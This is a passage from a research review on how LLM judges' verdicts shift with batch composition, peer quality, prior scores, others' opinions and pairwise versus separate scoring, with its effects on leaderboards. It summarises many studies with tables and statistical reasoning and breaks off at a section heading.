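Membership is the component closest to peer quality, because replacing weak peers with strong ones changes which answers are in the batch. But peer quality could account for more than a fifth of the effect, because some of its influence may be counted as order. If a judge reacts mainly to the answer just before the target, as interviewers do, shuffling the batch can flip the verdict by putting a weak answer where a strong one had been. That flip counts as an effect of order even though quality caused it. Quality could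 also account for less than a fifth, because membership includes differences between peers that are unrelated to quality, such as length or subject.

Random batches also vary little in average quality. If 40% of all student answers are correct, a target's 24 random peers include 9.6 correct answers on average, and about 96% of batches have between 5 and 14. Fewer than one batch in 50,000 would have 20 or more. Even if a judge reacted strongly to a batch of excellent answers, this experiment might not reveal it.

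Because the batches were random, the flip rates measure how much verdicts depend on the other answers in the batch, but not whether strong answers help or hurt the others.

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, found a similar split with a different model and task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick out the documents in a batch that are relevant to a search query. For each query, they followed one relevant document through 30 batches of ten. Random sampling of the model's output, which changed verdicts even when the prompt was identical, accounted for 55% of the variance. The order of the documents accounted for 36%, and the choice of the other documents for 9%, or about a fifth of the variance due to order and choice combined. Huang and colleagues call these shares a heuristic because the sources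 of variance are not fully independent.

They also give an example in which the rest of the batch should affect the verdict. The query asks about the role of sea otters in kelp forests, and one passage explains that sea urchins can destroy kelp unless predators control them. The passage never mentions otters, so a judge may reject it unless another passage in the batch explains that otters eat urchins. The judges in Xie and Alanwar's experiment had far fewer legitimate reasons to consider other items, since the comments were mostly unrelated and every student answer came with its own reference answer.

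### Swapping the texts or the verdicts

To test the two channels, Xie and Alanwar placed each of 200 targets per task among 24 random peers, once in the thirteenth position and once in the last, and stopped the smaller models just before they wrote the target's grade. They then edited what the model had read or written and recorded how its decision on the target changed.

| Edit | Decisions changed on harm and short answers |
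|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from another batch, same texts | 7–23% |
| Peers' texts from another batch, same verdicts | 9–26% |
| Both from another batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts one level lower | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the peers got alone | 2–12% |

Both channels clearly affect the model's decisions. Changing only the row of digits the model has just written, and none of the texts, can alter its next decision. Lowering the verdicts by one level usually changed many more decisions than shuffling them, so their content matters too. These counts don't show whether the target's grade also fell when the verdicts were lowered.

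The figures don't show the share that each channel contributes, because swapping both channels changed fewer decisions than swapping either one alone in seven of the ten combinations of model and task. One reason is that swapping only one leaves the model with verdicts that don't fit the texts. This mismatch, which doesn't occur in an ordinary batch, tended to make the model less certain about the target, so some of the change comes from the mismatch itself.

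In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of verdicts and content separately in newer commercial models. The models decided refund and insurance requests under written rules, with three similar past cases in the prompt. The requests were close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some attempts and denied on others. On policies paraphrased from real companies and agencies, changing only the past cases' recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the past cases had no recorded decisions, changing the facts in them from ones that supported denial to ones that supported approval lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 26 points.

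The past cases were near-copies of the request, and the model had not decided them itself, so these numbers don't apply to batches of unrelated answers. But they show that the two channels can have opposite effects. If the same happens in a batch, strong peers' texts could lower the target's score while their grades raise it, and a small average shift could be the result of two large effects that mostly cancel.

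### Commercial models and other formats

Xie and Alanwar's main experiment covers open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, three tasks in English, and one prompt template and one rewording of it. They first noticed the effect in a closed model, Jev 1.13, which moderated Chinese video comments. On two public test sets, grading comments in batches of 16 instead of one at a time changed 9% and 11% of decisions, while rerunning the same batches changed less than 2%. Grouping the comments by topic instead of leaving them in file order changed 7% and 9%. Jev 1.13 evaluates each comment against a shared context instead of writing a row of grades, so the verdict channel could not have caused these changes.

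Other commercial models also give different verdicts in batches. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found that screening studies in batches of 20 changed 1% to 14% of GPT-5-mini's decisions about which to include, depending on the review.

For GPT-5.4, a larger commercial model, the best evidence concerns the order of the items. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) asked models to score search results, 20 per prompt, and kept those above a fixed cutoff. They then shuffled the results and repeated the scoring, ten times in all. Any two of GPT-5.4's selections overlapped by 71% on average, about as much as two sets of 12 documents that share 10. GPT-5.4 still ranked the results slightly better than every model the researchers had trained for the task. Five of those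 trained models had almost equal ranking quality, but their overlap ranged from 66% to 84%.

Frohmann and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score several responses to the same prompt, as developers do when they select a better and a worse response to train another model on. The selected pair differed between two random orders 49% of the time, even though the researchers broke ties in a way that ignored the order. Ties were very common, and when the order decided them, the figure rose to 85%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers could not turn off random sampling for GPT-5.4. In the search task, shuffling also changed which documents shared a prompt, so the overlap reflects which documents were scored together as well as their order.

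A judge can also grade answers one at a time in a single long conversation, where it sees earlier answers and the grades it gave them but not later answers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested this with Grok-4.1-Fast on 50 reports by graduate students. They measured how well two sets of grades agreed on the students' relative standing, where 1 means perfect agreement. Grades given in alphabetical order and in reverse order agreed at 0.53. Agreement with grades from separate conversations was 0.37 for alphabetical order and 0.51 for reverse order. Repeated runs in separate conversations agreed at 0.67 or better, although that comparison used all 180 reports in the course. Reversing the order therefore appears to change a student's standing more than grading again would.

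An LLM's verdict can depend on the other criteria in the prompt as well as on the other answers. Many judges check one answer against a list of criteria, and putting all the criteria in one prompt saves money, just as batching answers does. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judging criteria separately and together on medical conversations with up to ten pass-or-fail criteria each. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of the criteria. But a single changed verdict is enough to alter a conversation's result, and all verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. Random variation can't explain this, because repeated runs of the same prompts agreed at least 98% of the time.

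*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that combining criteria made judgments less accurate in seven of eight settings. The smaller of its two judges, with 3 billion parameters, also accepted more answers that failed a criterion. The effects were weaker on the larger judge, which has 20 billion parameters.

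## Whether strong batches lower or raise an LLM's scores

Testing whether strong peers raise or lower a target's score requires peers of known quality. Few studies of LLM judges have used them, and the peers in those studies have ranged from search results to earlier verdicts and colleagues' opinions. Some studies replace weak peers with strong ones. Others compare an item's score in a batch with its score when graded alone, which measures the average effect of batching but not the effect of strong peers.

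### Better passages before the target

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, ran the experiment closest to the Moon example. Their judges read a search query and a batch of passages, and scored each passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (devoted to the query and containing the exact answer). The targets were passages that human assessors had scored 2. One version of the prompt placed passages with a human score of 3 before the targets, and the other placed passages with a human score of 0 before them. Chen and colleagues repeated this 20 times for each of ten queries.

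The table shows how the average score of the targets changed when strong passages replaced weak ones:

| Model | 4 passages, then 4 targets | 4 passages, then 8 targets | 8 passages, then 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.49 | −0.38 | −0.56 |
| GPT-4 | −0.59 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.39 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.39 | −0.02 | +0.05 |

The two GPT models showed a clear contrast effect in every setup. To compare its size with the benchmark, we have to count the other targets in the same batch as peers too. The average quality of a target's peers then rises by 1.1 to 1.7 points between the two versions. For each one-point rise in peer quality, the GPT models lowered the target's score by 0.3 to 0.5 points, compared with 0.2 points for the business school students.

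The drop is not excessive if the judge's leniency varies a lot, since with equal variances the benchmark would justify a fall of 0.35 to 0.42 per point in batches of this size. But the prompt defined each score in words, which should leave little leniency to correct for. The passages also answered the same query, so a perfect passage could have shown the judge what a target lacked. That is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because it should have moved the scores closer to the human score of 2, whereas GPT-4's average was 2.06 after eight irrelevant passages and 1.29 after eight perfect ones. Chen and colleagues did not test targets without earlier passages, so strong passages could have lowered the scores, weak ones could have raised them, or both.

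Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the effect appeared regardless of the model and the batch, but their results for Llama 2 70B contradict this. That model's contrast effect disappeared with eight targets and reversed slightly when eight passages came first. The average effect in the latter setup was small, but the effects on individual queries could be large. Strong passages lowered the targets' scores by 0.43 on a query about daily life in Thailand and raised them by 0.42 on one about the cause of Legionnaires' pneumonia.

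Chen and colleagues suggest that the reversal may be anchoring, because an earlier study found that people score a second document higher when the first is highly relevant. The two channels may also explain it. The model probably gave the perfect passages high scores before it reached the targets, and those scores may have raised the targets' scores while the text of the passages lowered them. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

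All four models are now obsolete, and each query provides less evidence than 20 trials with different targets would. One query had only 15 passages with a human score of 2, so the same targets came up repeatedly.

### Batches with few or many relevant items

A systematic review collects the research on a question, and its authors first screen titles and abstracts to decide which studies to consider. Hida and colleagues compared screening one study at a time with screening in random batches of 20, for five reviews in software engineering. They also calculated the *net shift*, which is the share of studies that batching moved from exclusion to inclusion minus the share it moved the other way. The table gives it in percentage points:

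| Truly relevant studies in the review | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Batching made Llama include more studies in the four reviews where few were relevant, and far fewer in the one where about half were relevant. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may normalize its decisions within each batch, which would move the share of studies it includes towards some intermediate level.

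A batch from the first review contains 0.6 relevant studies on average, and more than half of the batches contain none. A model that picks the most promising few from every batch will include studies that it would have rejected if it had judged them alone. In the last review, the average batch contains 10.6 relevant studies, so picking only a few excludes many of them. Range-frequency theory predicts this pattern, since a rater who follows it gives weak and strong batches almost the same average grade.

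The individual changes partly fit a simpler explanation, that batching only adds random errors. When a model excludes nearly every study, most random errors turn exclusions into inclusions because exclusions are far more numerous. In the review where 3.5% of studies were relevant, Llama moved 101 studies to inclusion, only 29 of them relevant, and moved 13 to exclusion, all of them relevant.

Random errors explain the last review's results less well, because they should have changed decisions in both directions. Llama changed its decision on about 80 of the 300 studies, switching from inclusion to exclusion on roughly 78 of them.

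But one such review can't establish normalization. It also differed from the other four in subject, criteria and size, any of which could have made Llama stricter in batches. Hida and colleagues arranged the batches in only one way and ran each condition once, and they describe the result as a pattern rather than a mechanism. GPT-5-mini also became stricter in the last review, though by less than half as much, and barely changed in three of the others.

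A better test would compare batches within one review. In the last review, most random batches should contain 6 to 15 relevant studies. If the model normalizes, it should be less likely to include a study of the same quality in a batch with 15 relevant studies than in a batch with 6.

Hida and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt giving the true share of relevant studies. If Llama had been adjusting its decisions to include a plausible share of studies, this sentence should have changed some of them. None of its 6,642 batch decisions changed, so any normalization seems to depend on the studies in the batch rather than on a share stated in the prompt.

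Batching also shifts different models' judgments in different directions on other tasks. Xie and Alanwar found that three of their four larger models flagged 9 to 17 percentage points fewer comments as harmful in batches than alone. Gemma-4-E4B and Granite also flagged far fewer in batches, but GLM-4-9B flagged 48% in both settings, and Qwen3-4B flagged 58% alone and 60% in batches. On short answers, Qwen3-4B passed 43% alone and 34% in batches, while Gemma-4-E4B passed slightly more in batches.

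A larger batch does not necessarily change the average verdict much. Huang and colleagues placed a relevant document among random others, and their model accepted it 26% of the time in batches of two and 27% in batches of ten. They measured how much the choice of other documents affected the verdict, but not whether better documents made acceptance more or less likely.

### Earlier items with their verdicts

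*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how eleven models judge an item when the conversation already contains other items and their verdicts. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each test item appeared alone or after 5 to 50 others, whose answers Temkit had filled in. In a "yes" history, 90% of those answers were "yes", and in a "no" history 90% were "no". Temkit built the histories from clearly good and clearly bad items, so a "yes" history resembles a batch of strong peers with high grades.

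Temkit concludes that judgments move towards the prevailing verdict. The overall effect size is −0.17 (the average shift is 17% of the standard deviation of the shifts). It is −0.34 for items on which a model's answers varied most without any history. Five earlier items had as much effect as fifty.

The signs make this conclusion doubtful. Temkit defines a bias score as the change in the probability of a particular answer compared with no history. That answer is "yes" for "yes" histories, and "no" for "no" histories and balanced ones. A positive score should therefore mean that the model followed a one-sided history. But the score after "no" histories is negative, and Temkit interprets it as a shift towards "no". The two readings have opposite implications for the probability of "yes":

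| History | Reported score | Change in "yes" by the definition | Change in "yes" by Temkit's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.107 | +10.7 points | −10.7 points |
| Half and half | −0.097 | +9.7 points | −9.7 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.049 | +4.9 points | +4.9 points |

Under the definition, any history of earlier items makes "yes" more likely, and a run of bad items raises the likelihood most. An item is then 5.8 points less likely to pass after good items than after bad ones, which is contrast. Under Temkit's interpretation, an item is 15.6 points more likely to pass after good items than after bad ones, which is assimilation.

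One of Temkit's follow-up experiments supports the definition. It measured how likely GPT-4.1 Nano was to give "yes" as its first word when reviewing code. The probability was 13% without a history and rose after both "yes" and "no" histories. In the code-review task, the model's bias score after "no" histories is negative, so a negative score seems to mean a shift towards "yes", at least for this model.

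On either reading, a balanced history changes the answers almost as much as a "no" history does. Most of the shift after a "no" history therefore seems to come from having any history at all, and only about one point from the history being mostly negative. Temkit's results show that earlier items affect later verdicts, but they are weak evidence that later verdicts move toward earlier ones.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* contains a clearer hint of assimilation. Its method looks for the first wrong step in each of several solutions. It puts the solutions in one prompt, marks a possible error in each, and scores the whole set using the probabilities a language model assigns to those marks. The score became misleadingly high when every solution had its error marked at the same step, wherever the errors really were. Once earlier solutions had set a pattern, the model assigned higher probabilities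 to marks that repeated it.

### An earlier score for the same item

Some studies remove the influence of other texts by showing the judge only an earlier verdict alongside the text it grades. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight judges graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts added a note with the attempt number, a statement that the text was a revision, and a random prior score between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the note. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B.

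This looks like movement towards the prior score, as the paper's abstract describes it, but a judge that became stricter on seeing any prior score would produce much the same result. This is because the texts were good enough that they would typically score between 3 and 5, and every prior score was below 4.

Varying the prior score separates the two explanations, and GPT-4.1 gave different results on two texts. Its average score for a short story was 5.00 without a note, 4.80 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt gave a prior score. Whether that prior score was 1 or 3.9 made little difference. For a summary, the average fell from 4.25 without a note to 3.82 with a prior score, but here the value mattered, because each additional point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27. This implies a score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1, and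 about 4.2 after 3.9, which is almost the same as without a note.

A warning to ignore the note removed only one of these effects. The summary's new score no longer depended on the value of the prior score, but it was still 0.46 points lower with the note than without it.

An experiment with categories gives better evidence of assimilation, because greater strictness would not explain why a judge chose one particular wrong label. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three classes: compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. When the prompt included a wrong label as the earlier verdict, the model chose that label for 19% of the messages, compared with 11% without it. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

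These results resemble those of Yao and colleagues, whose models approved more requests when similar past cases were marked as approved. In both studies, the judge had a reason to take the earlier verdict seriously, since a verdict on the same item or a near-copy is normally evidence about how to decide. A high grade for an unrelated answer is much weaker evidence, so earlier grades may influence the judge less in an ordinary batch.

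### Colleagues' opinions

When several AI agents discuss a question, a judge may see what the others said before it grades one agent's final answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate identical answers from 1 to 5, with and without seeing the opinions of six named people. The opinions were all correct, all wrong, or evenly split. Four models had written the answers after reading the same opinions.

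Guerra and colleagues summarize each judge's reaction in a coefficient $\gamma$, which their statistical model adds to the log-odds of a higher rating when all six opinions are correct and subtracts when all are wrong. Split opinions leave the log-odds unchanged. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B's $\gamma$ was 0.637, so correct opinions multiplied its odds of giving a higher rating by about 1.89 ($e^{0.637}$), and wrong ones divided them by the same factor. An answer that otherwise had a 50% chance of being rated 4 or higher would have a 65% chance beside correct opinions and a 35% chance beside wrong ones.

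Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini had negative coefficients on the same questions, so they tended to rate answers lower beside correct opinions and higher beside wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B's coefficient was almost zero. On two other sets of questions, Mistral's coefficient stayed positive, Gemma's and Llama's stayed negative, and Qwen's became positive.

A positive coefficient does not always mean assimilation, nor a negative one contrast, because the sign also depends on whether the target answer agrees with the opinions. Suppose six people wrongly claim that the Moon's phases repeat every 27 days. A judge that relies on them will raise the grade of a target answer that makes the same mistake. Because the opinions are wrong, this counts towards a negative coefficient. If the target answer had given the right figure, the same reliance would have lowered its grade and counted towards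 a positive coefficient. The coefficient combines both cases.

Most of the answers probably did not share the mistake. When models had read six wrong opinions on a TruthfulQA question, a text classifier gave their answers an average 33% probability of supporting the wrong claim, compared with 14% when they had read no opinions. Contrast could therefore plausibly explain the negative coefficients, since a sensible answer may look better beside six false ones. But 33% is too high to rule out agreement as part of the explanation.

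Guerra and colleagues also had four judges rate known right and known wrong answers with and without a correct answer that the prompt identified as correct. Including it lowered the average score for wrong answers from 2.32 to 1.60 and raised the average for right ones from 3.91 to 4.90. We would expect scores to move in both directions if a strong text gives judges information. Strong peers could therefore raise the grade of a good answer and lower that of a bad one without any bias, although ordinary peers aren't labeled as correct.

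### No direct test with rival answers

No published experiment appears to measure how an AI answer's absolute grade changes when strong rival answers to the same question replace weak ones. Several similar studies measure something else.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, showed the judge a scored example answer to a different question before it graded. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored four candidate answers in separate prompts, and Lail and Markham counted how often the best one got the highest score. This happened 71.7% of the time without an example, 72.4% with a good example and 73.8% with a bad one. This measure would not change if a good example lowered every candidate's score by one point, because all four prompts for a question contained the same example and the candidates' order would stay the same.

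Tripathi and colleagues describe a test of whether replacing a third answer reverses a judge's preference between two others. A reversal can show that the third answer matters, but a stronger third answer could lower both grades equally without changing the preference. Li and colleagues added a model answer worth the top score and counted how many absolute grades changed, but not how many rose or fell.

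The passages that Chen and colleagues used are therefore the best available substitute for rival answers, because they were candidate answers to the same query and their quality was known. But relevance to a search query is a narrower standard than the quality of an answer, and no comparable result exists for current models.

### Do the signs match those of human raters?

The studies of human raters predicted contrast between separate pieces of work and assimilation between contributions to a shared result. They were less clear about judges that write down a grade for each item before the next. The LLM results fit some of these predictions:

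| What the judge saw | Direction expected from human raters | Result for LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Better passages for the same query | Strong peers lower the score | Lower in both GPT models, mixed in Llama 2 |
| Batches with many relevant studies | Stricter than in weak batches, so that averages stay similar | Llama-3.3-70B fits, but only one review had many |
| Earlier items with their verdicts | Unclear, because texts and verdicts may work against each other | Either direction, depending on how the scores are read |
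| An earlier verdict for the same item | Towards the verdict | Towards it for labels; for scores, sometimes just lower |
| Colleagues' opinions | Unclear without a joint product | Opposite directions in different judges |

The match is best for the GPT models in the first row, where the peers were most like rival answers. Yao and colleagues' study also found that facts and recorded decisions had opposite effects. This is similar to the human face ratings, which showed contrast after people looked at faces and assimilation after they judged them.

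These experiments leave two of the predictions from human research untested. None of them compares the effect of strong peer answers to the same question with that of equally strong answers to unrelated questions, where contrast should be weaker. They also don't have a judge grade individual contributions to a joint product while the quality of the other contributions varies. In Guerra and colleagues' study, the agents discussed a question together, but each gave its own answer.

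The LLM results also depend more on the judge than the human ones do. Professors with strong colleagues received lower ratings on average across thousands of students, and a school that replaced some of those students would expect the effect to keep the same direction, whereas replacing Mistral-7B with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge may reverse it. Combining judges from different companies, as Artificial Analysis does, could partly cancel these effects in the average, but each verdict would still depend on which judge gave it.

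## Strong opponents in pairwise comparison and on leaderboards

Because a model wins less often against stronger opponents even when the judge makes no mistakes, a leaderboard has to separate each model's own strength from that of its opponents. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, does this with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every model $i$ a strength $s_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

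$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose $e^s$ is 1 for a weak opponent, 2 for the target model and 6 for a strong opponent. The target beats the weak opponent with probability $2/(2+1)$, or 67%, and the strong one with probability $2/(2+6)$, or 25%. Its win rate is 42 percentage points lower against the strong opponent, although its answers are the same.

Suppose another model has met only the strong opponent and won 40% of the time. Since $4/(4+6) = 0.4$, its $e^s$ is 4, twice the target's, so it should beat the target two times out of three, even though its win rate is lower than the target's 67% against the weak opponent. The correction works only if other comparisons connect the two opponents, since otherwise their relative strength is unknown. In practice, software finds the strengths that make all the observed verdicts most likely. Elo ratings are the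 same strengths multiplied by about 174.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each competitor has the same strength in every pairing, which implies that odds multiply across pairings. If the strong opponent beats the target 3 to 1 and the target beats the weak opponent 2 to 1, the strong opponent must beat the weak one 6 to 1.

A simple contrast effect does not violate this assumption. As with rewards in a GRPO group, it widens the gap between answers without changing their order. If the judge marks each answer down by a fraction $k$ of its opponent's quality, the gap between their scores grows from $q_A - q_B$ to $(1+k)(q_A - q_B)$. The assumption fails when an opponent changes which qualities the judge pays attention to.

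### Preferences that form a cycle

Three Moon answers could give the length of the cycle as 29.5, 28.5 and 27.5 days, with each less accurate answer better written. A judge that misses one-day differences but detects two-day differences would prefer the second answer to the first and the third to the second for their writing, but the first to the third for its accuracy. These preferences are *non-transitive*, and no set of strengths can reproduce them.

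In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one baseline model. They tested four trios of models and showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4–8% of the instructions, most often when all three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed one on 21–23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce.

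Position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of its place in the prompt, explains some of the cycles. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences. But Xu and colleagues found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences even on instructions where the order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more cycles.

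When Xu and colleagues averaged the preferences over all instructions, the cycles disappeared. Among 20 models, there was no trio in which each beat the next overall. The average win rates still didn't quite fit a single strength per model, as these figures with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge show:

| Opponent | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate | GPT-4o's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each other | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 68% |
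| Claude 3 Opus | 72% | 68% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo tie with each other, but GPT-4o ranks higher when the baseline is Llama 3 70B, and GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when it is Claude 3 Opus. Two models that tie should do equally well against any other model. The one-point difference against Llama could easily be chance, since AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions. The four-point difference against Claude is harder to dismiss, although GPT-4-Turbo was judging its own answers.

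Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% kept their rank between any two. These figures overstate the instability, because when two neighboring models swap places, both count as changes. Comparing all pairs and fitting the Bradley-Terry model brought the ranking modestly closer to Chatbot Arena's. Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, rose from 0.82 to 0.86 after a correction for answer length.

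Cycles also occur with other judges. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of trios formed a cycle, but 33–50% of the documents had at least one, because eight summaries make 56 trios. If each trio had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, 43% of documents would contain one. The cycles were too rare to affect the overall ranking much. Simple win rates over all pairs agreed with human rankings exactly as well as Bradley-Terry strengths did.

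Some cycles could be random errors by a judge that has one consistent order of preference. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven open-weight models. The models chose repeatedly between all pairs of 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, moral dilemmas, cities to compare by population and isotopes to compare by half-life. If there is only one order and the errors are independent, then when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. All seven models broke this rule more than random errors could explain, even when the wording of the prompt and the order of the items stayed fixed.

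Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several orders of preference, each of them consistent. Suppose a judge ranks three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each a third of the time. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two of the three orders. A judge could switch orders by valuing accuracy in one comparison and style in another. This can't be the whole explanation, because in several cases a single order best described a model's choices, yet the model still broke the rule. The models also weren't comparing AI answers, so the results show only that language models can have such preferences.

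### Opponents that only look strong

Direct comparison can also draw a judge's attention to superficial differences. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, compare this to an interviewer choosing between two engineers who picks the more fluent speaker over the one with better technical skills. They tested judges on 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the right answer only 36% of the time in direct comparison, which is worse than guessing, and 52% of the time when it scored the answers separately. GPT-4o-mini got 68% right in direct comparison and 78% with separate scores. For GPT-4o the difference was only two points, 86% against 88%.

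The judges often noticed an answer's flaws but chose it anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the flaws in the chosen answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 68% to 78% when it analyzed each answer separately before comparing them.

Tripathi and colleagues measured how often style alone changes a verdict. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six models, and recorded which answer each of four judges preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more learned or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its errors. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the direct comparisons, but overtook its rival only about 9% of the time when the judges scored the answers separately.

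The low figure doesn't prove that separate scores are more accurate, because a format that ignored all differences would also give stable verdicts. Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues is more convincing because the correct verdict was known. One answer followed three formatting instructions, and the other broke one, two or all three of them. Both formats usually identified the better answer. When they made the worse answer more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Separate scoring stayed about as accurate.

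Style can therefore affect a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated the rankings. All three models rose sharply in the ranking based on pairwise comparisons, while the ranking based on separate scores changed less. A model can lose to such an opponent even if its answers are better. The Bradley-Terry model can't correct for this because it treats every win as evidence of strength.

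The Bradley-Terry assumption also implies that a third answer should not affect which of two others the judge prefers. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced the third answer, two Llama 3 models reversed their ranking of the other two in 7–11% of cases if the replaced answer came last in the prompt, and in 14–17% if it came first. The researchers did not select stronger or weaker replacements, so the results don't show which of the two answers a strong third one would help.

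### Choosing between nearly equal answers

A pairwise win doesn't measure how much better the winning answer is, and many wins are narrow. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The judges still made the same choice in 86% of direct comparisons on average, but on more than a quarter of the tasks they departed from their usual choice in over 20% of trials.

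Yagubyan found no significant difference between the answers' scores across the 29 tasks and concludes that forced choices amplify quality differences that don't exist. But that test measures whether one model's answers are better overall, so it can show no difference even if one model's answers are clearly better on some tasks and the other's on the rest. Individual scores varied by about 0.6 points between trials, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of only 0.12. A typical gap of 0.36 is three times as large and probably reflects a small but real preference. Both answers also averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to differ.

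GPT-4o-mini's verdicts are more questionable. The model preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks, although A's scores were no higher than B's. Yagubyan attributes this mainly to position bias, but GPT-4o-mini had written the A answers itself.

GPT-5 clearly detected many real differences in direct comparison that its separate scores did not show. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested both methods on 7,000 pairs of answers. Separate scores from 0 to 100 tied in 60% of the pairs, while direct comparison tied in 4%. In 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, reference labels favored one answer, and direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 66% where the labels differed only slightly and 94% where they differed most. The labels themselves only approximate quality.

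A finer scale recovers some of these differences without direct comparison. A judge that assigns a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8 normally outputs 7, but its average is 7.4. In Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using this average raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's separate scores from 84% to 88% on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known preferred answer. Direct comparison reached 90.5%. More than half of the gap between the formats therefore came from how the scores were read out, not from the judge seeing only one answer at a time.

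The table shows how often each format identified the preferred answer:

| Pairs of answers | Judge | Direct comparison | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers (Jeong and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 78% |
| Deceptive answers (Jeong and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 86% | 88% |
| MT-Bench (Jeong and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 69% | 52% |
| RewardBench (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 90.5% | 88% |
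| RewardBench (Wang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena questions (*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good*) | GPT-5 | 81% | 61% |

The last three rows count a tie as half right. The MT-Bench preferences come from people. Direct comparison agrees with these preferences and the other labels better than separate scores do when the judge is capable and the answers are ordinary. Separate scores are better for weak judges and for answers designed to look better than they are. Direct comparison can also lose its advantage when picking the best of several answers on a fixed budget. Comparing all pairs of four answers takes six calls instead of four, and in a test that accounted for cost, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 both did worse with pairwise comparison than with separate scores.

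### Why the strongest model makes a poor anchor

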